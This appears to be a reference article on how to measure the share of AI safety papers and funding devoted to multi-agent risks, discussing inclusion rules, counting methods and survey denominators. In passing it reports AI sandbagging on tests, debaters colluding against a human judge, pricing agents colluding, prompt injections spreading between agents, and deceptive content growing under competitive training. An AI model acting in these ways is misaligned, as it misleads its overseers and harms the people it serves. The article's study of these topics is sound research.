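# Measuring the share of AI safety papers and funding devoted to multi-agent problems, 2020 to 2026

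## What the counts try to measure

AI safety research tries to prevent harm from AI systems, especially serious harm from advanced ones. Since 2020, a number of researchers and funders have said that the field mostly studies one AI system at a time, usually controlled by one person or company, and gives only a small part of its effort to multi-agent safety. Multi-agent safety is research on risks that arise from interactions among several AI systems, such as conflict, collusion or harmful collective behaviour. Calculating the share of safety papers, researchers or grants that concern interacting systems gives a rough test of what these researchers and funders say. Several projects have tried this, but their results differ, in large part because they counted different things.

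### Who makes the claim

Critch and Krueger (2020) made an early version of the claim in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, writing that much of the technical work people cited as relevant to catastrophic risks from AI dealt with one human handing tasks to one system. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) went further in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, writing that the "vast majority" of all AI safety research had focused on a single AI system, often with a single human implicitly in the background. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems and people, published the paper. Its announcement, *New Report*, applies the claim to policy discussion as well as research.

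*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, described safety research as "predominantly" about individual systems. It traced this to an assumption that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's, will arrive as a single system. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced its 2026 experiments on teams of AI agents, it said that the vast majority of safety research to date had studied a single agent. In June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind and three other funders opened a joint call for proposals, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, on the ground that a focus on individual models alone is "insufficient".

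These claims cover different things. Hammond and colleagues write about research, while Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) is about evaluations, the tests that developers and others run on models. The company wrote that most evaluations examine models in isolation. The funders' word "insufficient" is a judgement about need, which a count alone cannot confirm or refute. None of the writers gives a figure. Hammond and colleagues cite seven works as examples, and "vast majority" would fit a multi-agent share of either 1 percent or 15 percent. All of these writers also do or fund multi-agent research, and they offer the claim as a reason for it. They may well be right, but their claims don't show how large the imbalance is or whether it is shrinking.

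### One system, several systems, several people

An AI agent is a system that acts with some independence toward a goal, and its principal is the person, group or organisation it acts for. Single-agent alignment is research on making one AI system do what its developer or user intends. For example, an email assistant should answer routine messages as its owner would, and alignment has failed if it promises a customer a refund that the owner never meant to give. Critch and Krueger compare the relation to that between a chief executive and an employee. The executive has to understand what the employee can do, explain what she wants, and remain able to stop him if he starts to behave erratically, for instance by revoking his access to the building.

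Multi-agent safety problems can appear even when each system works properly on its own. Hammond and colleagues simulated two self-driving cars meeting an ambulance. They trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on the American rule of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The experiment was small, and the researchers deliberately chose conflicting rules. But each model had learned a good rule, so testing either one alone would probably not have revealed the problem.

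A multi-principal problem arises when AI systems serve several people or organisations whose aims differ. For example, one member of a family that shares a household assistant wants the heating up, while another wants the bill down. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) models this case mathematically as a single agent assisting N people whose preferences may differ widely. People who know the assistant will weigh their wishes against other people's have a reason to exaggerate. To counter this, the paper proposes inferring preferences from the work that people do for themselves. This succeeds if they obtain a large enough part of the rewards through their own actions.

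### Four cases of delegation

Critch and Krueger describe the relation between people and AI as delegation. They distinguish four cases, according to whether there are one or several human principals and one or several AI systems, and they always give the number of humans first.

| Case | Who delegates to what | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Single/single | One human to one AI system | An email assistant and its owner |
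| Single/multi | One human to several AI systems | A shopkeeper with separate agents for ordering, pricing and delivery |
| Multi/single | Several humans to one AI system | A family with one household assistant |
| Multi/multi | Several humans to several AI systems | Self-driving cars with different owners on one road |

One "human" in this scheme can be a company or a ministry if it is united enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. The scheme doesn't specify when an institution meets that condition. The same collection of programs may also sometimes be best seen as several systems and sometimes as one composite system. Both points affect how papers are counted. For example, a paper about a firm's team of coding agents could be classified as single/multi or single/single.

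Critch and Krueger preferred "delegation" to "alignment" because the meaning of alignment becomes unclear with more than two parties. A set of AI systems might count as aligned when each one serves its own principal, or only when the set as a whole serves its principals. They looked beyond single/single delegation because of what they call the multiplicity thesis. They argue that once one person can delegate effectively to one powerful system, outsiders will want a share in controlling it, and its makers may disagree about its use. The makers will also have an incentive to sell copies, and rival groups will have an incentive to build their own.

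Critch and Krueger's agenda contains 29 research directions, with twelve under single/single, four under multi/multi, and thirteen in the two mixed cases. These numbers partly reflect their rule of listing a direction that would help in several cases under the earliest one. Research on making AI systems transparent, for example, appears under single/single although it would be useful in all four cases. Sorting papers by this rule will give a lower count of multi-agent work than counting each paper in every case where it is useful.

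### Cooperative AI and its neighbours

Later in 2020, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) proposed cooperative AI as a field of research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. The paper defines the field's scope by contrasting vertical and horizontal problems. In a vertical problem, such as alignment, one party has priority, as the owner of an email assistant has over the assistant. In a horizontal problem, several principals have preferences that all deserve weight, so researchers study bargaining, credible communication, trust and commitment. For example, a driver may let another car cut in only if that car commits to moving on across the lanes rather than staying in front. Cooperative AI takes each party's preferences as given and largely leaves the task of getting a machine's preferences right to alignment research.

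Cooperative AI overlaps only partly with multi-agent safety. Dafoe and colleagues include tools that help humans cooperate with one another, such as language translation, which need not involve any interaction between AI systems. Hammond and colleagues treat collusion, which is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, as one of three main ways multi-agent systems fail, along with conflict and miscoordination. A list of cooperative AI papers would therefore differ from a list of multi-agent safety papers, even if the same careful person compiled both.

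Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others choose. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several AI agents by trial and error in a shared environment, often with no safety purpose. Dafoe and colleagues noted that many of the most celebrated results of multi-agent research came in games of pure conflict, such as chess, Go and two-player poker, where players have nothing to gain by cooperating. To check this, they sorted multi-agent papers using keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma", and compared how often different fields cited each group. They described this early count as rough. It measured the balance within multi-agent research, not the share of AI safety research that is multi-agent.

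Structural risk is harm that comes from the incentives and institutions around AI rather than from one system's fault or one person's misuse. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) illustrated it with the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers who felt pressure to impress a new chief executive had turned off the emergency brake. Kilian (2024) also uses the term in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*. Structural risk and multi-agent safety need separate names because cases like the Uber crash involve only one AI system, although competition between companies contributes to much of both.

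Pluralistic alignment is research on aligning AI with many people who hold different values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes models that present a range of reasonable answers, models that a user can steer toward a given perspective, and models whose answers match the spread of opinion in a population. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds the question of whether the standard comes from the judgements of a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. This work usually concerns one model and many people, so it is close to the multi/single case. Hammond and colleagues discuss it under ethics rather than safety, though they admit that the division is somewhat artificial.

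### Share and ratio

The share is multi-agent work divided by all AI safety work in the same body of papers, people or grants. The ratio is multi-agent work divided by single-agent work. The two are easy to confuse, and their values can differ widely.

In an invented example, a collection holds 1,000 safety papers, and 20 of them, or 2 percent, concern multi-agent safety. If the other 980 are all about single agents, the ratio of multi-agent to single-agent papers is 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. If only 200 of those same 980 are strictly about single-agent alignment and the rest cover other topics, such as deliberate misuse or regulation, the ratio becomes 20 to 200, or 1 to 10, while the multi-agent share is still 2 percent.

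In symbols, let *m* be the multi-agent papers, *s* the single-agent papers and *o* the papers that are neither. Then

share = *m* / (*m* + *s* + *o*)  and  ratio = *m* / *s*.

When *o* is zero and *m* is small, the share and the ratio are nearly equal (2.00 and 2.04 percent in the first version of the example). As more papers move from *s* to *o*, the ratio rises but the share doesn't change. A report of one multi-agent paper for every ten alignment papers may therefore describe the same collection as a report of 2 percent. The share suits the claim under test because that claim is about the whole field's effort. The ratio has the advantage of staying the same if a few hundred papers on regulation are added to the collection, but it depends heavily on how strictly the counter defines single-agent work.

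### Papers, people and money

Papers are the easiest thing to count because they are public and have titles and abstracts that a person or a program can sort. But a paper count gives a four-page workshop paper the same weight as a paper that took a large team three years, and it misses research that companies don't publish.

A count of people comes closer to measuring effort. Many researchers split their time, so a careful count uses full-time equivalents (FTE), in which a person who spends half the week on safety adds 0.5. Somebody has to estimate those fractions, often from outside, and the count tends to miss academics who work on a relevant problem without calling it AI safety. The report by Hammond and colleagues shows how much the unit matters. It is one paper with 44 authors, ranked from lead author down to advisers, and many of them hold posts at universities or AI companies where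 they also do other things. Their work on the report was surely a small fraction of 44 FTE.

Funding data show what funders chose to support, sometimes years before a paper appears. Grant databases leave out the salaries that AI companies pay their own safety staff. An announced sum may be a maximum, as with the "up to $10M" of the June 2026 call. Regranting, in which one organisation passes on money it received from another, can lead to double counting. The same sum also buys different amounts of research depending on the work, because a theorist needs little beyond a salary, while experiments on large populations of AI agents can require expensive computing.

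No official source publishes yearly figures on multi-agent safety, so every number comes from a separate project that chose its own sources, years and inclusion rules. When two numbers differ by a few percentage points, the field may have changed between the two counts, or the projects may just have classified the same kind of paper differently.

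## Deciding which work counts as multi-agent safety

Calculating a share requires deciding which works belong in the numerator. A paper on how trading agents might collude clearly belongs, but many other cases are harder. Researchers who train software agents to share a virtual orchard may never mention safety, and those who have two models argue with each other may only want to supervise one of them.

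### Three inclusion rules

A purpose rule counts a work if its stated aim is to reduce risks from interactions among AI systems. A subject rule counts any work that studies several interacting AI systems, whatever its aim. A usefulness rule counts any work whose results would help reduce such risks, even if that isn't its stated aim. Each rule also has a wide version, which accepts work on one AI system that serves several people.

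The purpose rule is the easiest to apply because a coder (the person who sorts the papers) can usually decide from the abstract, without predicting what the research will lead to. But the result depends on how authors describe their work, and many multi-agent researchers are computer scientists or economists who don't usually state a safety aim. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, noted that Google DeepMind's game theory and multi-agent team does not describe itself in terms of safety, although some of its work is probably relevant. The rule therefore wrongly leaves out some relevant work (false negatives). It can also let in a paper whose only link to safety is one sentence in the introduction, so anyone using the rule has to specify where the statement of purpose must appear.

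The subject rule depends on what researchers did, which is harder to misrepresent. It also fits the claim under test, which is about what safety researchers study. Its weakness is false positives. Applied to all of computer science, it would include papers on warehouse robots and teams of video-game players. Many of those papers are not in the body of safety research that forms the denominator, and a share only makes sense if everything in the numerator is also in the denominator. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 safety papers concern interacting systems, and a counter finds 50 more multi-agent papers elsewhere that state no safety aim. Adding the 50 to the numerator alone gives 7 percent. Adding them to both gives 70 out of 1,050, or 6.7 percent. Even that is too high, because the counter searched outside the safety literature only for multi-agent papers.

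Hammond and colleagues used a narrower subject rule in their report on multi-agent risks, leaving out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. This rule removes papers that just happen to involve several models, but the coder has to imagine a single-system version of each paper and judge whether the risk would be essentially the same.

Funders ultimately care about usefulness, but experts disagree about it more than about anything else in the classification. Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, scored ten research areas by how much they would help prevent AI from causing harm on the scale of human extinction. Critch gave multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) 2 out of 10 and gave 7 to computational social choice, the study of algorithms for making group decisions, but called the scores "entirely subjective".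 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, commented below the post that he would order the areas differently, though he had not thought about it deeply. He suspected that most of the disagreement came from different estimates of how large the various risks are. If so, a count under the usefulness rule partly reflects the coder's own view of the risks. The count therefore can't settle whether multi-agent safety is neglected, because people who argue about that also disagree about the size of the risks.

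### Cooperative MARL and game theory

Melting Pot, a set of tests for agents trained by MARL, shows how far the rules can diverge. DeepMind researchers built it to measure how well such agents cope with partners they have never met. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes more than 80 test scenarios, made by combining game worlds with populations of already trained agents. In one game, Clean Up, players earn rewards by harvesting berries, which grow poorly if the river gets too dirty. Each player would rather harvest and leave the cleaning to someone else.

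The Melting Pot abstract gives a scientific aim, better measurement of how agents generalise, and doesn't mention safety. Later, Leibo and colleagues suggest that the paper's scenarios could reveal whether a group of agents harms others around it, and they connect this to research on value alignment and AI safety. The paper clearly passes the subject rule. It fails the purpose rule if the coder reads only the abstract, but could pass if a brief remark later in the paper is enough.

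Critch gave multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) a low score for usefulness because companies will probably use it mostly to deploy fleets of fast-interacting machines. Critch had a higher opinion of projects that get separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings, which is close to what several Melting Pot games test. But Critch worried that machines could also learn to cooperate at the expense of humans. The Cooperative AI Foundation was more favourable to Melting Pot and granted $134,175 for a contest based on it.

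Game theory papers are hard to classify because a theorem about bidders in an auction applies equally to people, companies and software. The subject rule therefore needs an added condition that the paper applies the theory to AI systems. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), from the EuroSafeAI Lab, meets this condition and states a safety purpose. It tested 15 language models on 2,009 high-stakes scenarios based on classic games, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other although both would do better if they cooperated. Across all the games, the models reached the best joint outcome 62 percent of the time.

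Economists often study the same problems without a safety aim. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) survey how AI agents might set prices, bargain and search for trading partners. They report that independent pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices above the competitive level, which is the kind of collusion that Hammond and colleagues worry about. They also describe how agents that can read each other's source code, which people can't do, could cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. But their stated goal is to stimulate economic research, and they discuss the alignment problem mainly as a reason why AI agents may not behave as economic models predict. Their chapter therefore fails the purpose rule, though it passes the subject rule and, for any coder who regards collusion among pricing agents as a safety problem, the usefulness rule. Shallow Review's *Theory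 for aligning multiple AIs*, part of a 2025 review of safety research agendas, includes the chapter.

### Mechanism design, debate and other checks on one AI

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules, such as those of an auction, that would lead self-interested parties to produce a desired outcome. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, funds the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris to apply mechanism design to AI. The institute's announcement, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, describes two strands of their project, neither of which needs more than one AI system. One models how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its user's preferences over time, and the other concerns what such a system should remember or forget.

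The project's first paper, *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), has a broader scope. It begins with a single AI whose aims and abilities its designer does not know. The AI can hide an ability but can't fake one it lacks, so the designer has to worry about sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. If more capable systems are also better aligned, she can set permissions according to test results and do as well as if she had known everything about the AI. If more capable systems are worse aligned, testing doesn't help her, and her best option is to offer every system the same set of permitted actions.

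In the second half of the paper, Bergemann and colleagues discuss settings with several AI systems. They examine rewarding agents for accurate reports about one another, making one agent's reward depend on another's action, and using a weak AI to regulate a stronger one. A coder applying the subject rule would therefore count the project if she read the paper but not if she read the institute's summary. Neither document meets a strict purpose rule, because the danger in each is that an individual system has the wrong aims or hides what it can do. Where other agents appear, they are mostly part of the remedy.

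Debate is a proposed method of supervision with a similar structure. Two instances of an AI system make arguments and criticise each other's reasoning, and a human judge makes the final decision. Delaney and colleagues classified debate as a way of improving human feedback, while Hammond and colleagues call such proposals "implicitly multi-agent". Both descriptions are fair, since debate uses interacting agents for a single-agent purpose. Under the scope test that Hammond and colleagues use, a paper on whether the two debaters might collude against the judge would count as multi-agent safety, because collusion requires more than one agent, but a paper on whether debate helps judges to find the right answer would not.

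Some schemes place the checker inside the system. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. UK AISI also funds this work. The same developer builds both components for the same purpose, so a coder could call them two parts of one system. A workable convention is to count components as separate agents only when the researchers study how the components' aims might diverge. The weak regulator that Bergemann and colleagues analyse would then count, since it may have a bias of its own, but LawZero's checker would not.

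### Several people, competing developers and attackers

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) study how to combine the wishes of several people into one policy, a rule for what an AI does in each situation. A person's behaviour shows which policy she prefers but not how strongly, so the scale of the reward numbers used to represent her preferences is arbitrary. The obvious method is to choose the policy with the highest total reward across everyone, but doubling one person's numbers can then change the result even though her preferences are the same.

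The researchers therefore turn to voting, which needs only each person's ranking. There are far too many policies to rank one by one, so the researchers represent all possible policies as points in a geometric shape and measure rank by volume. If a person prefers a policy to those filling 70 percent of the shape, its rank for her is 0.7. Under the Borda count, a voting method that gives points for rank, a policy's score is the sum of its ranks across all people.

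Alamdari and colleagues call the people "agents", so a keyword search could easily classify their paper as multi-agent even though it contains only one AI policy. They say their aim is value alignment with many individuals, and they describe their work as closely related to pluralistic alignment. The paper passes the wide versions of the purpose and subject rules but fails the narrow ones. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) avoids the confusion by calling this kind of problem "multi-principal".

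Funders and researchers classify multi-principal work differently. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave Procaccia $233,264 for a policy aggregation project, while Hammond and colleagues treat pluralistic alignment as ethics. The 2025 Shallow Review put pluralistic alignment in its multi-agent group, under the heading *Aligned to who?* Reporting multi-principal work as a separate line lets readers include or exclude it.

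Races between AI developers also involve several parties whose choices affect one another, but the parties are companies or governments. An analysis of why two companies might cut their safety tests short fails the narrow purpose and subject rules, because the danger would exist even if their AI systems never interacted. Its usefulness again depends on the coder's view of the risks. In reply to Christiano, Critch wrote that existential failure was most likely to come from problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators, and suggested calling these problems "structural risk". Christiano had argued that aligned AI systems could take part in existing institutions such as markets and democracies. He agreed that those institutions need improving, but doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it. The broadest work of this kind, described in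 Shallow Review's *Aligning what?*, treats institutions, markets and cultures as things to align.

In some research, the race takes place during model training. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two small language models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news event, a model wrote two versions, a simulated audience of 20 people chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the winner. They looked for five kinds of harmful content, such as misrepresentation and disinformation, and found that it became more common in nine of ten cases. Some increases were large in relative terms but modest in absolute terms. For one model, the proportion of social media posts with disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent.

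El and Zou present this as a consequence of market competition, so the paper passes the purpose rule. It is less clear that its subject is multi-agent, because the competing messages came from the same model during training, and a single model trained to please an audience might deteriorate in much the same way. Counting the paper is still reasonable, since Hammond and colleagues include bad dispositions that come from competition in their list of multi-agent risks.

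Research on attacks against groups of language-model agents is easy to miss because researchers may write about security and never use the word "safety". The subject rule works better here if the coder looks at how the attack works. A hidden instruction on a web page that hijacks one browsing agent is a single-agent problem. It becomes a multi-agent problem if the hijacked agent passes the instruction on to other agents. Hammond and colleagues include attacks that spread this way, and attacks that combine several individually safe models to get around safeguards.

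### Eight works under the three rules

The table applies the rules to eight works, based on their abstracts, summaries or stated aims. "People only" means a work passes only the wide version of a rule. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which was not discussed earlier, is a paper on systemic risks from incremental AI development. Shallow Review lists it beside pluralistic alignment. Coders could reasonably disagree about several of the usefulness entries.

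| Work | Purpose | Subject | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melting Pot (Leibo and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bergemann and Morris project, from the UK AISI summary | No | No | Yes |
| *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari and colleagues) | People only | People only | People only |
| *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh) | No | Yes | Yes |
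| *GT-HarmBench* (EuroSafeAI Lab) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scientist AI (LawZero) | No | No | No |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | No | No | Yes |
| **Total, narrow version** | **2** | **4** | **6** |
| **Total, wide version** | **3** | **5** | **7** |

In the narrow version, the usefulness rule gives three times as many works as the purpose rule. These are deliberately difficult cases, so a count of ordinary safety papers would vary less. Small coding decisions also change the totals. If the coder reads the Bergemann and Morris paper instead of the grant summary, the narrow subject total rises to five. If she applies Critch's score for MARL to Melting Pot and rejects anything below 5 out of 10, the narrow usefulness total falls to five.

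Someone testing the claim that safety research concentrates on single systems could count work that states a safety aim of any kind and studies several interacting AI systems. *Moloch's Bargain*, *GT-HarmBench* and the Bergemann and Morris paper meet both conditions. This rule would also include work on debate, an oversight scheme that a strict purpose rule leaves out, so a careful count would list oversight schemes separately.

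### One label, several labels or fractions

A paper that qualifies as multi-agent safety may also fit another category. Under single-label counting, each paper goes into only one category. Delaney and colleagues picked the "single best fit" when a paper suited several, and *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 count of conference papers, assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains. Under multi-label counting, a paper goes into every category that fits. Hammond and colleagues did this with the 13 case studies in their report and placed all but one under two or three headings. For example, they listed a case in which German petrol stations' pricing algorithms appeared to collude under collusion, selection pressures and emergent agency. Fractional counting splits each paper equally among its categories, so a paper with two labels counts as half a paper in each.

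In a hypothetical set of 100 safety papers, two are only about multi-agent safety, 30 are only about human oversight of AI, eight are about both, and 60 are about other things. A coder who has to choose one label for each paper puts six of the eight that cover both topics under oversight and two under multi-agent safety.

| Category | Multi-label | Fractional | Single-label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent safety | 10 | 6 | 4 |
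| Oversight | 38 | 34 | 36 |
| Other | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Sum | 108 | 100 | 100 |

Single labels reduce the multi-agent count by 60 percent, from ten to four, but reduce the oversight count by only about 5 percent. In general, let *a* be the papers that belong to one category alone, *b* those it shares with others, and *p* the proportion of shared papers that the coder assigns to it. Then

single-label count = *a* + *pb*  and  multi-label count = *a* + *b*.

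A category loses most when *b* is large compared with *a* and when *p* is small. Both conditions probably hold for multi-agent safety. It describes a setting, while categories such as oversight, robustness and evaluation describe a goal or method, so a paper can belong fully to multi-agent safety and to one of these other categories. Coders may also favour the older category because they have seen more examples of it.

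Multi-label counting avoids this loss, but the categories can add up to more than 100 percent. The correct multi-agent share in the example is 10 out of 100 papers, not 10 out of 108 labels. Fractional counting keeps the sum at 100 percent, but its result depends on how finely the other categories are divided. If someone split oversight into debate and human feedback, and all eight shared papers fitted both, each would have three labels. The multi-agent total would then fall from 6 to about 4.7, even though the papers were the same. To measure a single category, it is simpler to decide yes or no for each paper, which gives the same count as multi-label counting.

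### Checking the decisions with two coders

Researchers can test whether a rule is clear by having two people apply it separately to the same papers. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the proportion of papers on which they make the same decision. Raw agreement is misleading for rare categories, because two people who reject nearly every paper will agree nearly all the time.

Cohen's kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. If *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance, then

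κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*).

Kappa is 1 when the coders agree completely, 0 when they agree as often as chance would predict, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Suppose two coders each mark 20 of 1,000 papers as multi-agent safety, and 12 papers are on both lists. Each coder marked eight papers that the other rejected, and both rejected the remaining 972.

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
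|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 12 | 8 |
| First coder: no | 8 | 972 |

They agree on 12 + 972 = 984 papers, so *pₒ* is 0.984, or 98.4 percent. If each had chosen 20 papers at random, the chance that both would say yes to a given paper is 0.02 × 0.02, and the chance that both would say no is 0.98 × 0.98. These add up to a *pₑ* of 0.9608. Kappa is therefore

(0.984 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) = 0.0232 / 0.0392 ≈ 0.59.

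If the two lists had no paper in common, raw agreement would still be 96 percent, but kappa would be about −0.02.

Both coders in the example would report a share of 2 percent, even though they disagree on 16 papers. Only 12 papers (1.2 percent) are on both lists, while 28 (2.8 percent) are on at least one. Reporting this range along with kappa shows readers how much the share depends on disputed papers. The disputed papers are also the best place to look for gaps in the rule. If most of them concern debate, for instance, the rule should say whether debate counts as multi-agent safety.

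Kappa varies with how common a category is, so values from different counts are hard to compare. If the coders had each marked 500 of the 1,000 papers as multi-agent safety and still disagreed on only 16, raw agreement would again be 98.4 percent, but kappa would be about 0.97. Rare categories also need large samples. If 2 percent of papers were on multi-agent safety, a random sample of 100 would contain only about two, too few to show whether the coders agree on them. Researchers can add papers that a keyword search suggests are relevant, but the kappa for that sample will not be the kappa for the whole collection.

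The coders must also record their decisions before they discuss them. Delaney and colleagues used a language model to check their labels and changed some as a result. Such a check can catch mistakes, but it measures agreement only if someone compares the two sets of labels from before the changes. A high kappa also doesn't mean the rule is good, since two coders who read only abstracts could both miss Melting Pot's relevance to safety.

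## Choosing the body of safety research to divide by

Two coders who agree about every multi-agent paper will still report different shares if one divides by 2,000 safety papers and the other by 45,000. Published surveys of AI safety give totals near both figures, and they differ on whether the field includes fairness, privacy, policy or image classifiers that fail on blurred photographs. Most of the surveys have no category for multi-agent work, so they can supply only the denominator.

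### Early surveys, 2020 to 2022

In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) surveyed papers published between 1985 and 2019. They wrote a search query for each topic, adjusted the queries on the Scopus database until about 90 percent of the results looked relevant, and then ran them on Web of Science and Google Scholar. They counted AI ethics and AI policy as safety research, along with technical topics such as explainability, fairness, privacy and adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model fail). More than 900 of the papers had "fuzzy systems", an older programming technique, as a keyword, which suggests that the queries also picked up a good deal of ordinary machine learning.

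None of the queries included terms for multiple agents, cooperation or collusion, so the survey could include a paper on conflict between AI systems only if the paper used a phrase from one of the existing queries, such as "AI safety" or "reward hacking". Juric and colleagues left out at least one other topic, verifiability, because they couldn't find a query that gave clean results, and they left wider coverage to future work. They charted the growth of each topic but gave no overall total. Their survey therefore shows where researchers might have drawn the boundary of safety research in 2020, but it can't serve as a denominator.

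Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, identified research mainly through citations, using a map of science from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that groups papers into clusters by citation. They drew three areas from three summaries of recent safety research: robustness, interpretability (understanding how a model works inside) and reward learning (training a model to work out what its goal should be). They found 42 clusters in which at least 5 percent of the papers contained one of their keywords and at least half concerned AI. After reading titles, they cut the list to 13. They then used random samples to estimate the share of relevant papers in each cluster, and dropped clusters below 40 percent. Eight clusters remained, with 15,197 papers. The largest held 4,406 papers, nearly all on adversarial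 examples.

Toner and Acharya wrote that their three areas did not cover all of AI safety, that the clusters contained some irrelevant papers, and that some relevant papers were probably in clusters they had dropped. For example, the map might place a paper on reward learning among ordinary reinforcement learning papers. Safety research that uses MARL has the same problem. If a cluster of 1,000 MARL papers contained 300 on preventing conflict or collusion, the 40 percent rule would discard all 300.

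*Researching Alignment Research* (2022) describes an attempt to derive categories from the texts themselves. The researchers collected preprints and posts from the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers discuss their work, and sorted them with k-means, an algorithm that divides items into a chosen number of groups by similarity. They chose five groups and acknowledged that the number was partly subjective. None of the five was about multi-agent work, but a topic that makes up 2 percent of a collection will rarely get one of only five groups, because the algorithm can usually fit the texts better by splitting a larger topic.

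### A very broad count and a selective one

The largest denominator comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at CSET. CSET staff labelled a sample of articles by hand, and ETO trained a classifier on those labels and applied it to English-language AI research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, around 2 percent of all AI research. This total is an estimate, since the classifier sometimes includes articles that aren't about safety.

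ETO defines AI safety research as work on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. The definition is deliberately broad and covers robustness, explainability, bias and testing. Its list of typical topics includes AI systems coordinating with humans or "other non-AI agents", but not with one another. Because the list is only a guide, a multi-agent paper can still qualify. A study of how to stop pricing agents from colluding probably would, since ETO assumes that designers don't intend their systems to break the law.

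It probably matters more that ETO leaves out research agendas and work on indirect effects, such as how widespread use of AI might destabilise some governments. The rule against agendas would probably exclude both the 2020 agenda by Critch and Krueger and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, which helped start the discussion of multi-agent safety. Young fields tend to produce many agendas, so this rule may remove a larger share of multi-agent safety than of an established topic like robustness.

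Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, were much more selective. They searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined an AI term with a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They ended the search in November 2023 and added papers found through 11 influential works. Screening reduced 2,783 candidates to 383. To be included, a paper had to state a need for safe AI (a form of the purpose rule) and have results that applied beyond one narrow use.

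Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the 383 papers into eight types of risk. The largest group concerned noise and outliers in data, and others concerned adversarial attacks, poor monitoring and unsafe exploration (an AI system trying dangerous actions while it learns). None of the eight types was for multi-agent risks, so a count based on risk type alone would find no multi-agent papers. However, they also classified the papers by method, and there they cite three examples of multi-agent reinforcement learning "with a focus on safety and cooperation" as one kind of agent simulation. Three out of 383 is 0.8 percent, but the true share may be higher because they did not set out to list every such paper.

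This is why a survey without a multi-agent category can't show that there was no multi-agent work. Suppose a field contains *m* multi-agent papers, a survey's search finds a proportion *r* of them, and its makers put a proportion *c* of those under a multi-agent heading. Then

reported count = *m* × *r* × *c*.

Without such a heading, *c* is zero, so the reported count is zero whether *m* is 5 or 500. Recovering *m* requires going back to the papers. One person could reread a collection of 383. For ETO's 45,000, a random sample of 1,000 would be enough to tell a share of 1 percent from one of 5 percent, though it would still miss any papers the original search missed.

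### When safety and ethics are counted separately

Juric and colleagues treated ethics as part of AI safety. More recent counts often separate the two, and there is evidence that different researchers work on each. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2026) collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched safety or ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant ones. Of the 6,442 that remained, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both.

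Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. They found that 83.1 percent of the links joined authors in the same category. Only 16.9 percent of pairs made up of a safety author and an ethics author were within five links of each other, compared with 21.5 percent when the researchers shuffled the labels at random. The separation is far from complete, since 51 percent of the authors in the network had matched keywords from both fields. Co-authorship also doesn't show what researchers study. Still, a list of safety papers drawn from well-known safety authors and laboratories will probably omit relevant work by ethics researchers.

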